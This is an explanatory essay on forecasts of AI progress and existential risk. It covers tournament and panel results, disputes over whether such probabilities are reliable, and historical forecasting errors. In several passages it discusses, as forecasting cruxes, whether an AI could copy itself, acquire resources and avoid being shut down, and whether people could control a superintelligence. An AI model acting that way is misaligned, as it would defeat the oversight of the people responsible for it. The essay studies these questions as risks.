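The choice of participants probably mattered too. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which worry about AI is common. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement adds that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% therefore comes from experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers, and other experts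 may well think differently. Some participants also blamed the format. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies from a team of a dozen mostly anonymous people.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, gives only weak support to the superforecasters' view of AI risk. The best predictors did give lower risks of AI extinction by 2100, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, but that expert group was only five people. The superforecasters also beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and many of them already knew each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions and beliefs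 about existential risk, so those questions don't show which group to believe either.

### Eight weeks on one question

Writing about the results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside dozens of other questions was too little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* later provided some support for this, finding that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried.

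The Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were recruited mainly through people in effective altruism and staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study. The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence of how opinion is divided in general.

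Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, reading the case for concern and holding video calls with opponents, while the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because a sceptic had persuaded them.

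By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the case for concern doesn't explain why these sceptics remained sceptical. The link the survey found between familiarity and worry may exist partly because worried people are more likely to read about AI safety.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. With the researchers, they came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

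There is a mathematical reason why this number is so small. Take two imaginary participants that Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate how informative a crux can be. One puts the risk at 25% and the other at 1%, and each has a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". Suppose it is the same question. A "yes" would move them to 6.2% and 3.37%, and a "no" to 29.7% and 0.41%. The gap now is 24 points, and the expected gap afterwards is:

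0.2 × (6.2 − 3.37) + 0.8 × (29.7 − 0.41) = 24

A "yes" would nearly end the disagreement and a "no" would widen it, but the average gap would stay the same. This happens whenever two people with consistent forecasts agree on how likely a "yes" is, provided the more worried one would stay more worried after either answer. A question can narrow the gap on average only if they also disagree about its likely answer.

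The question about METR met that condition, because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That increase of less than one percentage point would hardly affect the gap as the study measured it, but it is a big change for the sceptics, whose estimate would be ten times higher. If the concerned group stayed at 25%, its estimate would go from 250 times the sceptics' to 25 times, so the two groups would still be far from agreeing.

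Other questions in the study show where the two sides differ:

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
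| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The last row looks like near-agreement, and Karger presents it as evidence that the two sides disagree largely about when AI will become dangerous. That is partly right, but "severe harm" covers much more than existential catastrophe, including a 50% fall in population or a steep fall in well-being. If the sceptics' 30% is spread evenly over 1,000 years, it comes to less than 3% by 2100, even for this wider set of outcomes. People who think the danger is centuries away probably also expect their descendants to have time to prepare.

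The sceptics accept that very capable AI is coming this century. They doubt that it would soon take over, that it would often have goals leading to human extinction, and that society would fail to respond. They also expected about 350 years to pass between AI that thinks better than people and AI that dominates them. Some argued that physical abilities matter too and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. Those arguments may explain a delay of decades, but 350 years seems hard to defend unless people stay in charge of the machines for most of that time.

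Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that some animals died out when more intelligent humans arrived. Each group also said it would find it highly informative if its own peers changed their minds. That could be a sensible way to notice new evidence, but it also means that people in each group can wait for one another to change their minds first.

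Even so, several sceptics objected to being called unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### The 2026 panel

The Institute now runs a standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition is a commercially available system that:

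- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates depend on that assumption, the median expert's overall chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption, which implies that the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s.

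In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts, but on this panel they expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. The panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average moved. Superforecasters seem to have changed their views more after nine months of AI progress than after four months of argument, though the rating measures impact and not danger.

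The next round, in May and June, asked about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two imagined futures for 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median chances of an AI catastrophe were:

| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
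|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Because these forecasts are conditional on how fast AI improves, readers can combine them with their own estimates of that speed. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and applies the slow-progress forecast to all other cases, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

The table doesn't show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, because a world in which AI advances quickly probably differs in other ways too, such as how hard governments are trying to slow it down. The Institute claims only that the comparison partly isolates the added risk. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

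The 10% is also lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for a catastrophe of the same size by the same year, even though the tournament's question did not assume rapid progress. The estimate is lower despite AI's enormous improvement in between, most likely because the Institute asked different people. The tournament's AI experts were a small group drawn heavily from circles that already worried about AI, while the panel includes economists and people from industry.

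Experts and superforecasters thought smaller events were much more likely. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a single event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The public's median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies overall chances of about 31% and 35% by then. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. A catastrophe as the panel defined it would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the 50-death threshold, so the 62% is not a forecast of catastrophe.

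### How a forecast of a vote became a probability

The panel will settle the AGI question by a vote, so the Institute can eventually score the answers even if people never agree on whether AGI "really" exists. But a forecast of how the panel will vote isn't quite a forecast of what will happen, and an earlier report on the panel confused the two.

That report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explains that the survey instead asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress.

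The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and 20% would choose it even if it hadn't. If this expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the correct answer to the survey is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

An answer of 23% would imply that the expert gave rapid progress less than a 5% chance. But some people may have answered the simpler question by mistake, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted to doing so. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% can't be converted into a probability.

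The Institute corrected the wording. Karger defended the question, arguing that researchers need something they can score, and that asking people to predict their peers is useful when someone is too stubborn to report events fairly. He also said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings. Those points are reasonable, but it would be better to do as titotal suggests and ask people directly what they expect, then ask separately how the panel will vote.

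Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that participants had no option slower than the slow scenario, which included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. If the panel still uses the same scenario, its 2% figure for slow progress refers to a future that still includes considerable progress.

### Whether anyone can justify these probabilities

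The tournament and the panel were designed carefully enough to show clearly what people believe, but not that those beliefs are well founded. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the beliefs are not well founded and that governments should disregard them. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince someone who doubts a probability.

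The forecaster could use induction, working from a base rate as insurers do with drivers. But there are no similar cases for extinction by AI, and the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply to today's technology and not the technology people fear.

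Deduction, or calculating from a reliable theory, works for estimating the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and can estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves subjective judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to the tournament's results. A quarter of its AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. The participants' written reasons included few quantitative models and were mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

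Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't tell from a good track record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. A forecaster might know the true probability of every event but never give a forecast below 1%. On questions whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would worsen the forecaster's average Brier score by only about a three-millionth of a point. They calculate that detecting it would take around a trillion forecasts.

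That number depends heavily on the set-up, in which most questions aren't about rare events. A test designed for rare events could be much shorter. Suppose someone keeps giving 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 unrelated events would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a few hundred suitable questions would be enough to expose the error. The more serious problem is that skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to AI, and asking more questions about floods can't show whether it does.

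Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because forecasters, like AI researchers, are self-selected, and worry about extinction attracts people to forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof. This principle is defensible for lawmaking, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

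Karger answers that governments can't avoid relying on forecasts. When legislators hold hearings on AI risk, they already assume the danger is big enough to deserve their time, but they rarely say how big they think it is. Like Carlsmith, Karger thinks published numbers let people see where they disagree, and he compares them to the surveys of expected inflation that central banks have used for decades. The comparison supports recording what people believe and tracking how it changes. It doesn't show that the numbers are accurate, because inflation forecasters learn within months how wrong they were, and people forecasting AI risk usually don't.

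Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader is right to ask, because confidence that a policy would make extinction more likely needs the same kind of evidence as confidence that extinction is likely.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that forecasters keep using numbers but give more than one. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence guarantees only one star, so your "belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have stars, but this would hide the fact that you haven't seen half the die. Similarly, a 25% risk from AI could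 come from someone with strong evidence on both sides or from someone guessing with almost no evidence, and a policymaker would want to know which. Lohn's method would stop people from presenting ignorance as a measured risk, though it doesn't produce new evidence.

### What each side would have governments do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses expert probabilities to argue for a halt. It cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence at least a 10% chance. It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale disaster. It concludes that avoiding extinction requires global coordination covering every relevant company and government.

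Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. The same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high, and the essay gives no good answer.

How much the disputed probability matters depends on what people would have to give up for a policy. Suppose an international halt would remove half the risk. If the concerned group's 20% is right, the halt would lower the chance of existential catastrophe to 10%, which could justify giving up a great deal. If the sceptics' 0.12% is right, it would lower the chance by about one in 1,700, and the case for it would depend much more on what people lost by waiting for better medicine and the other benefits of AI.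 None of the forecasts is reliable enough to show which figure is right, so they can't settle whether to halt.

Governments can take cheaper measures without settling this disagreement. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Both groups also said that independent tests of whether AI can copy itself and resist being shut down could change their minds, and a government could pay for those tests.

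Governments are unlikely to wait for agreement on the probabilities. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the 2026 panel each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after that round closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this didn't count towards the forecast because both models had already been released.

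## How earlier forecasts of AI turned out

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when AI would reach various milestones. Enough of those dates have passed to show where forecasters tend to go wrong, though nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100.

### Dates that came too early

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts back to their sources, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Simon was predicting only what machines would be able to do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. Even so, the forecast was wrong by decades. In 1957 he had also predicted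 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It happened after 40, so a missed date is poor evidence that something will never happen.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date.

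Some of the most embarrassing quotations from the period may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Most computer scientists were more cautious than Simon. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. About six in ten chose a period that has now ended, and the others have not yet been proved wrong. Muehlhauser finds that few experts after about 1973 saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules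 to one narrow job. So it is unfair to say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Just over a third of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and they had placed AI about as far in the future as the rest. This fits the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. The data gave less support to another joke, that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

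The study's most striking finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had taken to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. AGI researchers expected AGI soonest, which could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm.

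In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 45 years. By 2024, that figure was 18 years. The expected wait had fallen by 27 years in eight years, so these later surveys also don't fit the joke that advanced AI always stays the same number of years away.

Armstrong and Sotala also give a reason to distrust such dates that doesn't depend on their data. Experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI get no such feedback. Forecasters are also much better at predicting how long steady work will take than when somebody will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable idea was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI produced 14 years later.

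In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals are still training radiologists. AI has become good at reading some kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

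Elon Musk similarly predicted in 2015 that cars would be fully self-driving in about two years. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Hinton and Musk both foresaw a real ability but underestimated how much else a job or product would need.

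### What the tournament's first results show

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake about AI. By September 2025, the Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. Four of the 38 concerned AI's performance on tests. Three of these were about MATH (competition problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

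| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an outcome favours one forecaster over another. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

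2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Someone who started undecided between the two groups would end up more than 98% confident in the experts.

But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so they weren't independent. Anyone who had learned in 2022 that models would do surprisingly well on MATH would have raised their other three forecasts.

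Suppose, as an extreme case, that rapid progress would make all four results certain and slow progress would make them all impossible. If an expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and a superforecaster gives it 10%, each result favours the expert by 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives 39 to 1, but the correct ratio is still 2.5 to 1. All four results depend on whether progress is rapid, so once one is known, the other three add no evidence.

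The true ratio for the tournament is between about 3 and 65, probably towards the lower end. At 3 to 1, the undecided person would be 75% confident in the experts, which is a reason to give them more weight on AI progress but not to disregard the superforecasters.

Some of the experts' success in forecasting AI may come from a general optimism about their own subjects. They expected more of AI than the superforecasters did and were more accurate. Experts also expected more of green technology, but both groups' forecasts were far too high, and the experts were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from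 experts.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

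The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and that simple rules do well on both. Assuming no change would have worked very badly for AI. Extending the trend is harder for forecasters to beat, and anyone who forecasts a departure from it should have a specific reason.

Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had no link to their beliefs about existential risk. This is not very surprising, since predicting the price of hydrogen has little to do with judging whether people could control a superintelligence.

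A question due in 2030 may distinguish better between the two sides. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1. A "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, so even if they are right, the result will be very weak evidence that they forecast better.

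### A year forecast by people who expected rapid progress

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in AI in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had found the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. According to Epoch AI's analysis, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Their forecasts are therefore a useful test of whether people who worry about AI exaggerate what it will do next.

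| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
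| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecaster did well on the benchmarks. Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. But the errors look bigger compared with the expected improvement. Forecasters expected the SWE-bench score to rise by 16 points, and it rose by 9. They expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points, and it rose by 47.

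The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Combined, the forecasts were almost exactly right. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had also overreacted to o3, writing in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

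The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, at about half the true figure. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years guessed too low. One reason is that the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. But that explains only part of the error, because many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

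They were also wrong about how the public would react. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem was about a third of what they expected. Some forecasters thought job losses and safety fears would cause a surge of concern in 2025, but that didn't happen.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons, but Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

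About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges should contain it. The share that did was between 70% and 87% for the five benchmarks, 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. On benchmarks, then, these forecasters judged their uncertainty fairly well.

None of this shows that their longer-range views are right. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

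The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very rapid progress, helped run the survey, and several of its staff took part. According to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated the speed of progress. A colleague chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes, which is a weakness, although most outcomes were published numbers that anyone could check.

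Accurate benchmark forecasts don't imply that high-level machine intelligence is roughly on track for 2030, though the group says a naive reading suggests this. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Someone with that view could predict every score in the table correctly and still expect AGI to take decades.

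### Forecasts that events overtook

More recent forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three. The forecast was too low, but two extra problems are weak evidence of a leap in ability.

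A clearer case is the panel's spring 2026 forecast of the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR's time horizon. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

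Nobody can say whether a model has since passed 3.4 hours on the same test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that, as of October, METR had given no 80% figures for newer leading models.

In the same panel, experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or about nine months at METR's slower long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days. That would put the date in early 2027, so the experts were forecasting a sharp slowdown, perhaps without meaning to.

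In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. In August and September of that year, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of them put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

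AI solved one of the problems within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that a fluid obeying them can, in theory, reach infinite speed at a point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours and built heavily on a strategy from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

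A 60% forecast for 2040 isn't wrong just because the event came early. A better test is the probability experts gave to it happening so soon. Even that is hard to interpret, because the question resolves only when the Clay Institute accepts a solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication. A proof announced in September 2026 couldn't count until September 2028 at the earliest.

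Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, had read this rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will probably resolve as "no". If it does, Mayland's 2% will earn a better Brier score than the experts' 10%. So the forecasters who score best on that question may include people who thought AI was nowhere near solving such a problem. The experts' low figures for 2030 may also partly reflect the delay rather than doubts about AI, but nobody can tell how much.

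The 2030 outcome is still uncertain. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, and that its president has said the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute's *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας*, a Greek translation of its statement of 4 December, adds that there is still value in assessing solutions without rushing.

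In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems and might need a year or a year and a half. In June 2025, the institute's president said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on any of them. Hassabis was wrong about who would solve one first, but his date was only about two months too early. The president, who had less reason to exaggerate, was much further off.

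### What a good short-range record can support

Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests with checkable answers. Their predictions of when AI would take over a whole job, or alarm the public, have tended to be too early. AI revenue, however, grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. These cases are not a random sample, and most of the underestimates come from a single boom in language models, so the next errors could go the other way. For planning over the next year or two, the measured trend is still a better starting point than the median expert's date.

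A forecast that uses the wrong growth rate can look accurate after one year and still be far off after ten. After one year, forecasts based on METR's long-run and recent doubling times, 196 and 123 days, differ by a factor of about two, which is within the uncertainty of METR's measurements for the best models. After ten years, they differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

A good record of forecasting benchmark results is also relevant to only part of the disagreement about catastrophe, namely how capable AI will become and how soon. Someone who expects AGI earlier because of the experts' better results on AI should raise their estimate of any risk that depends on AGI. But when both groups in the tournament assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. Even a perfect record on capability wouldn't resolve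 that difference, because benchmark scores don't show what a very capable AI would try to do or whether people could stop it.

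## How scenarios of very rapid progress are built

Extending a measured trend assumes that whatever drives it will continue much as before. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years usually think the trend will steepen, because AI will take over the research that produces better AI. The idea is about 60 years old, but people have only recently tried to use it to forecast dates.

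### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

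Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. People can build a machine that outdoes them at all intellectual work.
2. Designing such machines is part of that work, so the machine can do it better than people.
3. The machine it designs can design a better one still, and the improvements keep coming faster.
4. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind.

Nobody can test step 1 in full yet, but tests of AI on mathematics, programming and research show how close it is. Step 2 follows from Good's definition, and researchers can now measure a weaker version of it by estimating how much present AI speeds up AI research. In October 2026, these estimates ranged from no detectable acceleration at Google DeepMind to roughly a doubling of pace at Anthropic. The argument depends most on step 3, which has the least data behind it. If each new design is harder to find than the last,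 a machine better than any human designer could still make slower and slower progress.

### When feedback explodes and when it fades

Economists have an equation for research that gets harder as it goes on. Thomas Kwa applies it to AI in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026):

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, or the capability developers get from a given amount of computing. The left-hand side is how fast S is rising, and R is the rate at which people and machines do research. β sets how quickly further gains get harder. When β is 0, every doubling of S takes the same amount of research, and when β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much as the one before. Kwa assumes β is between 0.3 and 1.

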